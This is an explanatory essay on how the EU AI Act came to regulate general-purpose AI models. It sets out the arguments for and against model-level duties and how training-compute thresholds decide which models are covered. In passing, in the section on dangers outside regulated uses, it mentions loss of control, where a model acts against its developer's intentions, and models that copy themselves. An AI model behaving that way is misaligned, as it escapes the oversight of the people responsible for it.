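# Regulating foundation models whatever their use, and the limits of writing the rules in advance

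## Models, systems and uses, and how European law came to regulate models

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many different tasks. The same model can translate a contract, write software, answer a patient's question or rank job applicants. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term in 2021 (Kutterer 2024, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*), and ChatGPT made such models widely known at the end of 2022. Since then, legislators in several places have put legal duties directly on the companies that supply them. These model-level rules apply however the model is later used. Use-level rules vary with the model's purpose, so a tool that ranks job applicants carries duties that a recipe generator does not.

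Most of the European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, regulates finished AI products according to what they do. Chapter V instead regulates "general-purpose AI models", the Act's term for roughly what engineers call foundation models, and sets a stricter tier for the most capable of them. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, pointed out this difference in approach in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024). American state laws and federal bills follow a related design.

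The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the Act in April 2021 without any separate duties for models. Negotiators added these duties, now Chapter V, over the next two and a half years. To see why, it helps to know how an AI product reaches its users and how European law already dealt with product safety.

### Who supplies what to whom

A recruitment tool can involve three organisations. One company trains a large language model and sells access to it through an API, which lets other firms' programs send requests to the model and receive its answers. A software firm uses that access to build a tool that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. An employer buys the tool and uses it to help decide whom to interview.

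The first company has made a model and the software firm has made an AI system. According to Recital 97 of the Act, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online copy, legislators distinguished the two to provide legal certainty about which rules apply to which. A model is a component that becomes a system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. In the recruitment tool, those parts include the page where the employer uploads CVs, the instructions sent to the model with each CV, and the screen that shows the ranking.

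The legal text draws the boundary less clearly than the example does. Article 3 of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines an AI system and a general-purpose AI model, but not an AI model. It describes a general-purpose AI model as an AI model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into a variety of downstream systems. This leaves unclear where a model ends and a system begins. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reports that, more widely, definitions of systems are well developed while definitions of models are sparse and often derivative, which causes practical problems for a law that gives model suppliers and system suppliers different duties.

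Under the Act, the model company is the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, and the software firm is the "provider" of an AI system. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. Placing a model or system on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. This normally triggers the provider's duties. Recital 97 lists several ways to place a model on the market, including through an API, by direct download and as a physical copy. The model company has therefore placed its model on the market even though it has never given anyone a copy.

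The software firm is also a downstream developer, meaning a firm that modifies someone else's model or builds a system on it. The Act's nearest term, "downstream provider", differs slightly because it includes a company that builds a system on its own model. The employer is a deployer, meaning a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than a personal, non-professional activity. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, a company that trains a model and sells a chatbot built on it is the provider of both the model and the chatbot.

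The employer can also become a provider itself. Suppose it uses a general chatbot instead of the recruitment tool to rank applicants. Under Article 25, again in the Commission's edition, the employer has changed the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, so it becomes the system's provider and takes on all the duties of that role. The chatbot's supplier is no longer the provider of that particular system but must help the employer, for instance with technical documentation and information about known failure modes. The supplier doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

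*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) uses a similar hiring example to trace the duties down the chain. The software firm has to manage the risks of its tool, document it, build in human oversight, and put it through a conformity assessment, the procedure a provider uses to show that a system meets the Act's requirements. The employer has to supervise the tool in operation, train the staff who use it, and keep its logs for at least six months. To do this well, both need information about the underlying model that only the model company can provide.

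All of these duties are ex-ante regulation, which applies before any harm has happened. The software firm must assess its tool whether or not the tool has ever treated an applicant unfairly. Ex-post liability applies after harm, as when an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejected sues and a court awards compensation. The AI Act's fines for model providers belong with the ex-ante rules, even though they too come after the event, because the Commission can impose them without showing that anyone was hurt. Under Article 101, in the Commission's edition, it can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently.

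### Intended purpose and the four risk levels

The AI Act grew out of product-safety law. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) traces it to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's traditional template for regulating product safety. Under this kind of law, a manufacturer must identify its product's intended use, address the dangers the product presents in that use, and confirm that it meets the legal requirements before selling it. The AI Act keeps much of this framework, including the CE mark that appears on toys and electrical goods.

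That whole procedure depends on the product's intended purpose. Article 3 defines this as the use the provider intends for a system, including the context and conditions of use, as the provider describes them in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A small pump poses different dangers in a garden pond than in a dialysis machine, so its manufacturer can test for the relevant ones only after deciding which use it is selling the pump for. The stated purpose also limits the manufacturer's responsibility to the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, rather than everything a buyer might do. European legislators kept this approach when they amended the Act in July 2026. A recital to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes the safety function of an AI system as an intended purpose "determined by the provider of the system".

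The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems into four levels of risk, from unacceptable to minimal, as the Library of Congress summarized in *European Union* (2021). The Act keeps these levels. It bans some practices and allows high-risk systems only if they meet mandatory requirements. Limited-risk systems have transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI, and the remaining systems have few or no obligations.

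Carey observes that the Act identifies high-risk systems by their function and never defines "high risk" as a concept. These systems are either safety-relevant parts of products that other EU laws already regulate or tools for one of the uses listed in Annex III. Recruitment is one of those uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. Kutterer reports that the Commission estimated in 2021 that high-risk applications would make up no more than 5 to 15 percent of all AI applications, and that it offered this figure partly to answer critics who feared overregulation.

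This scheme assigns a risk level according to purpose, so it is easy to apply to the recruitment tool but not to the underlying model, which has no single purpose. If legislators had classified each model by its most dangerous possible use, nearly all capable language models would have been high-risk, because almost any of them can rank job applicants or assess a loan application. Their providers would then have had to design safeguards, such as human oversight, for workplaces they knew nothing about. If legislators had instead classified each model by the purpose its provider declared, a provider could have avoided any obligations by declaring a harmless purpose or none.

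The 2021 proposal avoided the problem by placing almost no obligations on model suppliers. Kutterer quotes its one relevant recital, under which suppliers of software components and "pre-trained models and data" should cooperate, as appropriate, with the providers of AI systems. By her account, the Commission assumed that a firm building a high-risk system would get the information it needed from its suppliers. It was thinking mostly of narrow models trained for one task, such as classifying images. Such a model has its own purpose, and the firm that buys it knows what it is getting.

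### What each draft changed

The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, and the directly elected European Parliament must both agree to an EU regulation of this kind. Each adopts its own version of the Commission's proposal, and the two then negotiate a common text with the Commission's help, in meetings called trilogues. Governments take turns chairing the Council for six months each, and the text on general-purpose AI changed under three consecutive chairs between mid-2021 and the end of 2022.

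Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in late 2021, added an explicit exclusion for general-purpose AI to the draft. France reversed this in the first half of 2022. Its text, which Kutterer dates to 15 June 2022, added a title on general-purpose AI systems and extended some of the high-risk requirements to their providers where the systems served high-risk uses. The Czech Republic then brokered the position that the Council adopted on 6 December 2022. That position kept the extension but left the details to a later implementing act, which is secondary legislation written by the Commission. Kutterer interprets the deferral as a way to avoid a clash between governments whose views were diverging.

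The Council's version was still essentially a use-level rule. It covered general-purpose systems but imposed duties on their suppliers only in connection with high-risk uses, and a supplier could avoid those duties by excluding such uses in its terms. In the recruitment example, the model company could have forbidden high-risk uses, including hiring, and would then have had no further duties under these provisions.

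OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council settled its position. By January it had more than 100 million users. Its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). Parliament was working on the legislation more slowly than the Council, which gave its members time to take the new products into account before they voted.

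Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. Its new Article 28b put duties on the providers of foundation models, even if the models had no high-risk use. Kutterer describes the main duties. A provider had to design, test and analyze its model to find and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment. It had to involve independent experts in this work and document any risks it could not mitigate. Kutterer lists three further duties for providers of generative models, which produce content such as text or images: to disclose that the output comes from AI, to design the model so that it does not generate illegal content, and to publish summaries of the copyrighted data used in training. General principles on matters such as human oversight, privacy and non-discrimination applied to both foundation models and AI systems.

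This was a large change for the model company in the example. Discrimination in hiring is a foreseeable risk to fundamental rights, so the company would have had to look for it and reduce it even if its terms of service prohibited using the model for recruitment. But the drafting was rough. Parliament had put these duties in the part of the Act on high-risk uses, which Kutterer thinks led to inconsistencies, and the political groups argued over them. The Council and Parliament also used different legal definitions, and Genna (2024) recalls in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* that this made it difficult to tell how far apart their positions were.

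Parliament and some national governments disagreed about foundation models enough to endanger the whole AI Act. Parliament insisted on binding rules. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated an informal paper that rejected binding duties on these models. They wanted a single category of model, whose developers would regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Some governments, the French in particular, feared that heavier obligations would hold back European developers.

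As a way out, the Commission proposed dividing the models into tiers. Providers of ordinary general-purpose models would have light duties, mostly documentation, while providers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to assess and reduce the dangers. Genna thinks the Commission probably borrowed the idea from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which puts extra duties on the very largest. He also sees a weakness in the analogy, because legislators could identify the largest platforms by counting users in a market they understood, whereas in 2023 nobody had an equally settled measure of how dangerous a model was. The negotiators defined the upper tier by capability and added a presumption based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

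The Council and Parliament reached political agreement along these lines on 8 December 2023. Parliament's Article 28b would have required every provider of a foundation model to identify and mitigate foreseeable risks. The largest change was that the agreement kept this kind of duty only for the systemic-risk tier. The duty to publish a summary of training data became wider than in Parliament's text, covering all general-purpose models and all their training content. The agreement also kept codes of practice, but gave them a smaller role than the November paper had. Providers could use a code to demonstrate that they were meeting their legal duties, but those duties were binding whether or not they signed it.

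Several governments remained unhappy, and Genna reports talk of reopening the negotiations. This was a real possibility, because four member states can be enough to block a decision in the Council. But the member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024. Parliament endorsed it on 13 March and the Council on 21 May. According to European Sources Online, it was published in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July.

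Chapter V as enacted applies to a general-purpose model "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", and its duties do not depend on a particular use. Article 53 sets out the duties of every provider of such a model, with some exemptions for open-source releases. It requires the model company to give the software firm enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet the firm's own obligations under the Act. The 2021 proposal had left this to contracts. When the system is high-risk, Article 25 also requires the two companies to specify the necessary information, technical access and other assistance in a written agreement. Article 55 adds duties for systemic-risk models.

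Commentators disagree about whether these changes broke with the risk-based design of 2021. Kutterer thinks they did not, because systemic risks are by nature not confined to one application, so the legislators broadened the range of risks that the Act covers but kept its method. Carey thinks they did, because the law now applies a yes-or-no test to each model instead of grading risk in proportion. Kutterer's reading of the method seems closer to the text, since the heavier duties still apply to the models that legislators considered more dangerous. Carey's other objection, that the Act addresses systemic risk only at the level of models although the harm comes about through systems, is harder to answer. A system that causes such harm may get little scrutiny unless its use is on the high-risk list.

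### When the rules began to apply

The Act came into application in stages. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties of general-purpose model providers began on 2 August 2025, and enforcement of them began on 2 August 2026. For the year in between, providers had legal obligations that the Commission had no power to enforce. This was partly because Article 113, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, brought in the chapter on penalties in August 2025 except for Article 101, which covers fines for model providers. During that year, a company that knew it was developing one of the most advanced models still had to notify the Commission, for example, and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks.

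Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the American law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In December 2026 the Commission can therefore enforce Chapter V against the provider of a model released last autumn, but generally not yet against the provider of one released in spring 2025.

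The July 2026 amendments kept these dates but postponed the main high-risk rules, which now start on 2 December 2027 for recruitment tools and the other uses in Annex III. The Commission set out in 2021 to regulate uses and hardly considered models. Yet the model company in the example already has duties that the Commission can enforce with fines, while the software firm has another year before the high-risk requirements apply to its recruitment tool.

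## The case for regulating models whatever their use, and the case against

The case for giving the model company in the recruitment example duties of its own depends partly on what those duties would be. A documentation duty requires a provider to record what it knows about its model and pass this on to customers or regulators. A safety duty requires it to look for dangers in the model and reduce them. Documentation usually costs less, and some of the arguments for model-level rules justify documentation duties but not safety duties.

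### What only the developer can see or change

In April 2023, while Parliament was still working on its text, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023), in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*, urged legislators to regulate models during development as well as in use. They argued that a firm building on a model needs to know about its training data and the gaps in its testing, but usually cannot get or interpret this information, while the developer can. They concluded that the law should hold developers accountable for their data and design choices. The final Act adopts much of this reasoning. Recital 101, in the European Commission's edition, justifies the documentation duties by downstream firms' need to understand the models they build on.

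A software firm can learn a good deal about a model without the developer's help. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten open models for bias in hiring. They generated pairs of fictional applicants for jobs in 76 occupations and asked each model which of the two to call for an interview. They then changed one applicant's name and graduation year to signal a different race, sex or age, and left the rest of the profile alone. The final run took roughly 24 hours on one graphics processor. Many software firms could afford a test like this, which would show whether a model disfavors older applicants.

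Finding the cause of the bias took more access, because the researchers had to compare each finished model with its base version, which has had the initial training on large amounts of text but not the post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. They could do this only because the developers had released both versions. Post-training lowered the callback rate of older applicants by 3.6 percentage points on average, and eight of the ten models shifted against them. For one family of models, Olmo, the researchers also had versions saved partway through post-training, and there the age bias grew during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers. The customer of a closed model normally has none of these earlier versions, so it has little hope of tracing the cause of a bias even though it can measure one.

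The information argument is therefore stronger for causes than for symptoms, and it mainly supports documentation duties. It also assumes that developers won't disclose enough voluntarily, which seems likely. A developer has a commercial reason to publish what makes its model attractive and leave out the rest, and a small customer can rarely insist on more.

Justifying safety duties on the same grounds would require showing that only the developer can fix the problem. Gebru and colleagues go too far in saying that harms such as hate speech and leaked personal data "can only be addressed in the GPAI model itself". Stability AI, which develops open models, points out in *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models* that ordinary developers can fine-tune such models to reduce bias or toxic output without much computing power. The software firm could also delete graduation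 dates from CVs before sending them to the model. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, makes a more defensible claim in *Protect the EU AI Act*. It accepts that application developers can reduce errors, but argues that the model's data and design choices affect the safety of everything built on it. This supports safety duties for flaws that downstream firms can fix only badly or at great expense.

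### Fixing a flaw once

Another argument for regulating models is that it costs less. Many products share one model and its flaws. The provider can fix a flaw once, while its customers would each have to fix it separately. The Future of Life Institute calls foundation models a "single failure point" for this reason. The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* compares regulating only applications to inspecting the rooms of a building and ignoring its design.

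Suppose 1,000 firms build products on one model that has a flaw. Each firm could find the flaw and work around it for €20,000. Or the provider could correct the model for €2 million, after which each firm would spend €3,000 checking that the correction works in its own product. The table compares the costs when the flaw matters to all 1,000 firms and when it matters to only 50.

| Who fixes the flaw | Firms affected | Provider's cost | Firms' total cost | Total |
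|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm | 1,000 | none | €20 million | €20 million |
| The provider | 1,000 | €2 million | €3 million | €5 million |
| Each firm | 50 | none | €1 million | €1 million |
| The provider | 50 | €2 million | €150,000 | €2.15 million |

The provider's correction saves each affected firm €17,000, so it pays for itself once the flaw matters to at least 118 firms. In general, correcting the model is cheaper when n × (c − k) is greater than F, where n is the number of affected firms, c is what each would spend on its own fix, k is what each still spends on checking, and F is the provider's cost. The argument is strong for flaws that matter in most products, such as a tendency to leak personal data. It is weak for flaws that matter in only a few products, and it fails when a flaw's effects vary so much between products that k comes close to c.

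A supporter of use-level rules could reply that the market will solve this problem, because the provider could correct the model, charge each of the 1,000 firms an extra €2,000, and leave everyone involved in the sale better off. But the firms would pay only if they could tell a corrected model from an uncorrected one, and for that they need the information that documentation duties provide. The market solution also covers only harms that also hurt the firms. A rejected applicant is not a customer of the provider or the software firm, and may never learn what happened.

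Flaws also extend beyond one provider's customers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Correcting one provider's model would therefore leave much the same flaw in its competitors' models. This favors a rule that applies to every major provider over one that relies on a conscientious few.

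It also suggests that the usual remedy, in which each provider tests its own model, is incomplete. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models would call them back less than half the time. By this measure, the base models excluded 5.6 percent of applicants and the finished models 17.3 percent. Most of the increase came from closer agreement between the models, probably about who was better qualified, which is partly what employers want. But the finished models excluded 20.1 percent of the older group and 14.5 percent of the younger one. The experiment used short synthetic profiles and fairly small models, so the exact rates may not carry over to real hiring. Still, no provider could have discovered the pattern by testing its own model. The researchers want central regulators to run standardized audits that compare models, and suggest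 that firms use more varied training data. If regulators instead prescribed one correction for everybody, they could make the models more alike.

### Who can carry the duties

*A law for foundation models*, a 2023 post on the OECD's AI policy site, objected that the Commission's 2021 proposal would make a firm building a high-risk system responsible for risks arising from data and design choices it could not inspect. The firm would face fines of up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, while the model's provider would escape responsibility. The argument is that it is unfair to demand the impossible of a small firm when a larger one could do the work, so the law should require the larger firm to do it. The Future of Life Institute (2022) credited an early version of this argument to ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI, which warned that leaving general-purpose systems out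 of the Act could stifle innovation.

Gebru and colleagues especially criticized the Council's version, which let a supplier avoid its duties by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions. They compared such disclaimers to privacy notices, which rarely inform people about what happens to their data. In their view, large developers would use the disclaimers to pass all liability to companies with fewer resources and less access to the model.

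Small firms made the same complaint. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* (2023) asked for independent assessment of very large models, warning that dominant providers would otherwise shift compliance onto their customers. But the Alliance also represents firms that might develop models, and it wanted those left unregulated. Its position follows if fairness depends on size and resources, because fairness then supports duties for a large provider with small customers but gives no reason to regulate a start-up whose model a large bank has bought.

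The choice of which firms to regulate may affect how safe the product is, as well as who pays. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), describes how placing duties only on downstream firms could make the product less safe. In the paper's mathematical model, a general-purpose developer first invests in safety, a specialist firm then adds more, and the two share revenue that rises with the safety of the finished product. Each firm's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds.

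Suppose, for example, that the model company raises a product's safety to s₀ and the software firm then raises it to s₁. The firms split revenue of 4 × s₁ equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The model company therefore earns 2s₁ − s₀², and the software firm earns 2s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)². Without regulation, each firm maximizes its profit by adding one unit of safety, so the product reaches a safety level of 2 and each firm earns 3.

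Now suppose the law requires the software firm, but not the model company, to reach a safety level of 1.6. The model company can then do nothing, because it knows the software firm must make up the difference. It earns 3.2, more than before. The software firm has to supply all 1.6 units and earns only 0.64, but that is still better than leaving the market. The rule has lowered the product's safety from 2 to 1.6. If the law also requires the model company to reach at least 0.7, it can no longer do nothing. Its most profitable choice is again to add a full unit, and the product returns to a level of 2.

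The effect depends on the downstream standard being weak. With the same numbers, a standard of 2.4 for the software firm alone would make the product safer but leave that firm with no profit. The example also fixes the revenue split, whereas the firms in the paper bargain over it. Laufer and colleagues find the backfiring effect across a wide range of settings, and that suitable standards for both firms can do better than standards for either one. The theory treats safety as a single quantity that a regulator can measure, and nobody has yet shown the effect in a real market. It still gives a reason to think use-level and model-level rules work better together. It also supports safety duties for providers, since better documentation would not change the model company's incentive to do less.

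### Dangers that belong to no regulated use

Use-level rules do little about a person who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen, because that person has no regulated purpose to declare and will not carry out a conformity assessment. Criminal law already forbids what the person is planning, but it puts no duty on the company whose model gives the help. In a loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, there may be no harmful use. If such dangers are serious and the provider can reduce them, some duties have to apply to the provider before anyone uses the model.

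The AI Act adopts this reasoning for its stricter tier. Recital 110 lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities, problems of control, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It describes systemic risks as growing with a model's capabilities and reach, and none of the risks it lists depends on the model's intended purpose.

The argument supports safety duties, but only limited documentation duties. Telling the software firm about a model's knowledge of virology does not stop a stranger from using that knowledge, although telling a regulator might. The argument also applies to far fewer models than the other arguments. A model that can translate contracts but has no dangerous scientific or technical ability poses none of the risks just described.

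Some prominent opponents of model-level rules now concede part of the case for them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that lawmakers should regulate harmful uses and leave development alone. Yet the firm's paper *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* also calls for protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks, and for a national standard of model transparency.

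### Objections to any model-level rule

The case for relying on use-level rules is that harm depends on how a model is used. The same sentence from the same model can be harmless in a novel and dangerous in a medical record. Teichmann notes that the people who deploy a system decide who uses it, for which tasks and with what human checks. If harm depends on those decisions, the law should address the people who make them, and the provider of a recipe generator should not bear the cost of rules needed for hiring tools. The position has political support in the United States, where, according to *Free to Build*, a bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 would bar states for three years from specifically regulating model development.

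Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give the most developed version of this view in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A phishing email, for example, may only tell someone that a deadline is close and that they should open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never receives. To prevent phishing, the model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. They think the same is true of biological weapons, because most of the questions a terrorist would need to ask are general questions about biology. They make a similar argument about disinformation, citing research that accurate but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. A model that never stated a falsehood could still produce such misleading content. They would put the main defenses outside the model, for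 example in email scanners.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some safety questions can be answered at the level of the model, so their argument does not defeat all model-level safety duties. They say their essay is mainly about misuse and that the argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They also name exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce in any context. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. He is right, judging by the limits and exceptions in the original essay.

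The phishing example is also weaker now than it was in 2024, when a person typically asked a model for a piece of text and did the rest alone. An AI agent that writes the email, prepares the attachment and collects the stolen passwords has access to most of the missing context, so its provider has a better chance of detecting the attack.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves propose that anyone who hosts a model should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, whatever the model is used for. They observe that a host can review an account's hundreds of queries after the fact, which is much easier than judging each query as it arrives. Their argument is better understood as an attack on relying on a model's built-in refusals, and as a warning about who does the testing. A developer that searched hard for ways to attack people with its own model might have to admit that it was knowingly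 releasing a dangerous product, so Narayanan and Kapoor want outside parties to lead that testing.

A related objection is that nobody can fully assess a model before deployment. Researchers at Stanford made this point in 2021, according to *Foundation Models* (Bonat, Cavicchini and Valer). Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of the software company Databricks, develops it in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026). He asks how a test could predict what a system will do with a tool that did not exist when the test was run. He would judge systems mainly by what they do in practice, with continuous independent assessment and responsibility for actual harm.

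This objection does limit what testing before release can establish, but a provider can know of some risks without knowing how its model will be used. *A law for foundation models* gives the example of GPT-4: OpenAI knew that its training data was skewed toward English, because more than 60 percent of websites are in English, and could expect worse results in other languages. Stoica, too, would keep testing before release as a baseline. The objection is therefore a reason to continue a provider's duties after release rather than a reason to drop testing before release.

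CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, instead sees a benefit in giving one company primary responsibility before sale, to avoid duplicated compliance, and suggests that company could be the system's provider. After sale, when unforeseen harms appear, it wants responsibility shared along the whole chain. This is a fair challenge to the cost argument, because if the software firm has to test its finished product thoroughly anyway, the model company's tests may duplicate some of that work. Those tests are worth having where they reveal something product tests would miss, such as an ability the recruitment tool never uses.

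Opponents also appeal to precedent. a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* presents rules on use as consistent with the history of technology regulation, and others have compared a general-purpose model to a hammer, which no manufacturer can make incapable of hurting people. The Future of Life Institute answers that companies sell access to models as products in their own right, and that limits on making and distributing a technology can reduce the harm done by people who misuse it. Governments control explosives and dangerous pathogens before anyone has misused them. Stoica's comparison, that we don't imprison people for being capable of crime, has a similar weakness, because two of the activities he says society governs well, driving and medicine, require people to show competence before they start. But the reply applies only to models that are dangerous in roughly the way explosives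 are. For an ordinary model, the comparison with a hammer remains reasonable, and the case for regulation has to rest on information, cost or fairness.

### Objections to covering too many models

Other critics accept that some models need rules but think legislators have applied them to too many models. Parliament's 2023 definition covered any model trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, with no minimum level of capability. Read literally, it covered small open language models that were already weak by the standards of the time, and Stability AI feared that it also covered models for forecasting the weather or filtering content.

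Stability AI was mainly concerned about the burden on people who share models freely. Under Parliament's text, an independent researcher who published a slightly improved version of an existing model could have had the same duties as a corporation releasing a powerful new one. The company thought that the researcher, unlike a corporate compliance department, could not manage these duties, so people would stop sharing their work. Fewer outsiders would then be able to examine models for faults. This is a serious drawback, because open models give outsiders some of the information that documentation duties are meant to provide, as the hiring study illustrates.

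The company proposed amendments under which the full duties would apply to a model only if somebody deployed it, or intended to, in a system of concern such as a high-risk one. High-risk systems could use only models that met those duties. Open models released for research would be outside the rules, and those offered commercially for low-risk purposes would have to follow only general principles. To stop developers from simply denying any high-risk intention, authorities could infer it from a developer's contracts, public statements and financial interests.

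This would work fairly well for the recruitment tool. The software firm could not use a non-compliant model, so any provider that wanted the firm's business would have an incentive to meet the standard. But the amendments make a model's duties depend on its use again, so they do not cover dangers that arise outside the regulated uses. A research release that could help somebody design a weapon would have escaped the main duties because nobody intended it for hiring or medicine. An exemption that also took account of capability would address most of Stability AI's concern without leaving this gap.

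Critics also expected that heavy duties would protect the leading companies. A16z argued that large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to complicated rules while start-ups can't. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, likewise warned that applying every obligation to every provider could consolidate the dominance of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It proposed much lighter duties for models that are not systemically important. *A law for foundation models* made a similar proposal, and the final Act has two tiers. These objections are to uniform duties and have little force against safety duties that apply only to the largest developers. They have more force against documentation duties, since even modest paperwork can burden a company of five people. That burden has to be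 weighed against the benefit to the company's customers, which may be small if it has few of them.

In November 2023, about thirty organisations from Europe's digital industry objected to the tiers themselves, saying that the concept of a "high-impact" model "cannot be measured and is not future-proof", according to Agence Europe's *Thirty organisations insist on need to base approach to legislation* (2023). A few days later, industry associations added in the BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023) that the proposals were inconsistent with the Act's technology-neutral, risk-based approach. The first criticism, if entirely right, would undermine legislators' answer to the complaints about researchers and start-ups, which is to confine the heavy duties to the most capable models. Without a way to identify those models, legislators would have to regulate nearly everyone or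 nobody, or regulate companies instead of models.

Even an imperfect measure can distinguish a frontier model from one that a student trained on a laptop. It is harder to classify the models in between and to keep the measure accurate as capabilities change. The thirty organisations did not reject every model-level duty. They asked legislators to focus on information sharing, cooperation and help with compliance along the value chain, which is similar to the case for documentation.

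## Which models are covered: generality, training compute and designation

To classify a model under the AI Act, a provider has to establish whether the model is general-purpose and, if so, whether it presents systemic risk. Both answers rely heavily on training compute because a provider can quantify it. Compute alone doesn't settle either question, and most of the difficulty lies in cases where relying on it would misclassify the model.

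### What makes a model general-purpose

The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. For other models, the definition depends mainly on "significant generality" and a wide range of distinct tasks. It doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range, how different they must be, or how well a model must perform them, so a start-up may not be able to tell whether the definition covers its model.

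The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a simpler criterion. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language (including speech and computer code), images from text, or video from text. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

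The figure of 10²³ comes indirectly from Recital 98 of the Act. The recital says a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision (predicting missing parts of the data). The Commission looked at eight models of roughly that size and estimated that training them had taken between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. It had first proposed a threshold of 10²², as the law firm Clifford Chance notes in *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?*. The Commission raised the figure after dropping several reference models that academics and non-profits had trained purely for research.

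The condition about outputs includes language because, in the Commission's view, a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other type of output gives such a wide range of abilities. Image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but the Commission included them because people can use them to make many kinds of content.

The criterion is only indicative, and the European Commission gives examples where it fails. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to transcribe speech generates text and is well above the threshold, but if it can only transcribe, it isn't general-purpose. Neither is a music generator that sings lyrics. A chess program or weather model trained with the same compute doesn't meet the criterion at all, because it generates none of the listed outputs. Conversely, a model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP is general-purpose if it can perform a wide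 range of tasks. Providers of these exceptional models have to rely on the vague definition in Article 3(63).

### Estimating training compute

For most language models, a provider can estimate training compute from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words or parts of words that the model reads. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in training. The computer performs about two, a multiplication and an addition, to process the token, and about four more to work backward through the model and calculate how each parameter should change.

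Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10²⁵. Meta released models of these two sizes in 2024 as part of its Llama 3 family. The table compares them and two of the Commission's smaller reference models with the threshold for general-purpose models and the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk.

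| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²³? | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | No | No |
| 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | Yes | No |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |

In the first two rows, the result depends on whether models are measured by training compute or by parameter count. The model with 600 million parameters is above the lower compute threshold and the one with 3.8 billion is below it, because the smaller model was trained on eleven times as much text. The billion-parameter yardstick in Recital 98 would reverse both results.

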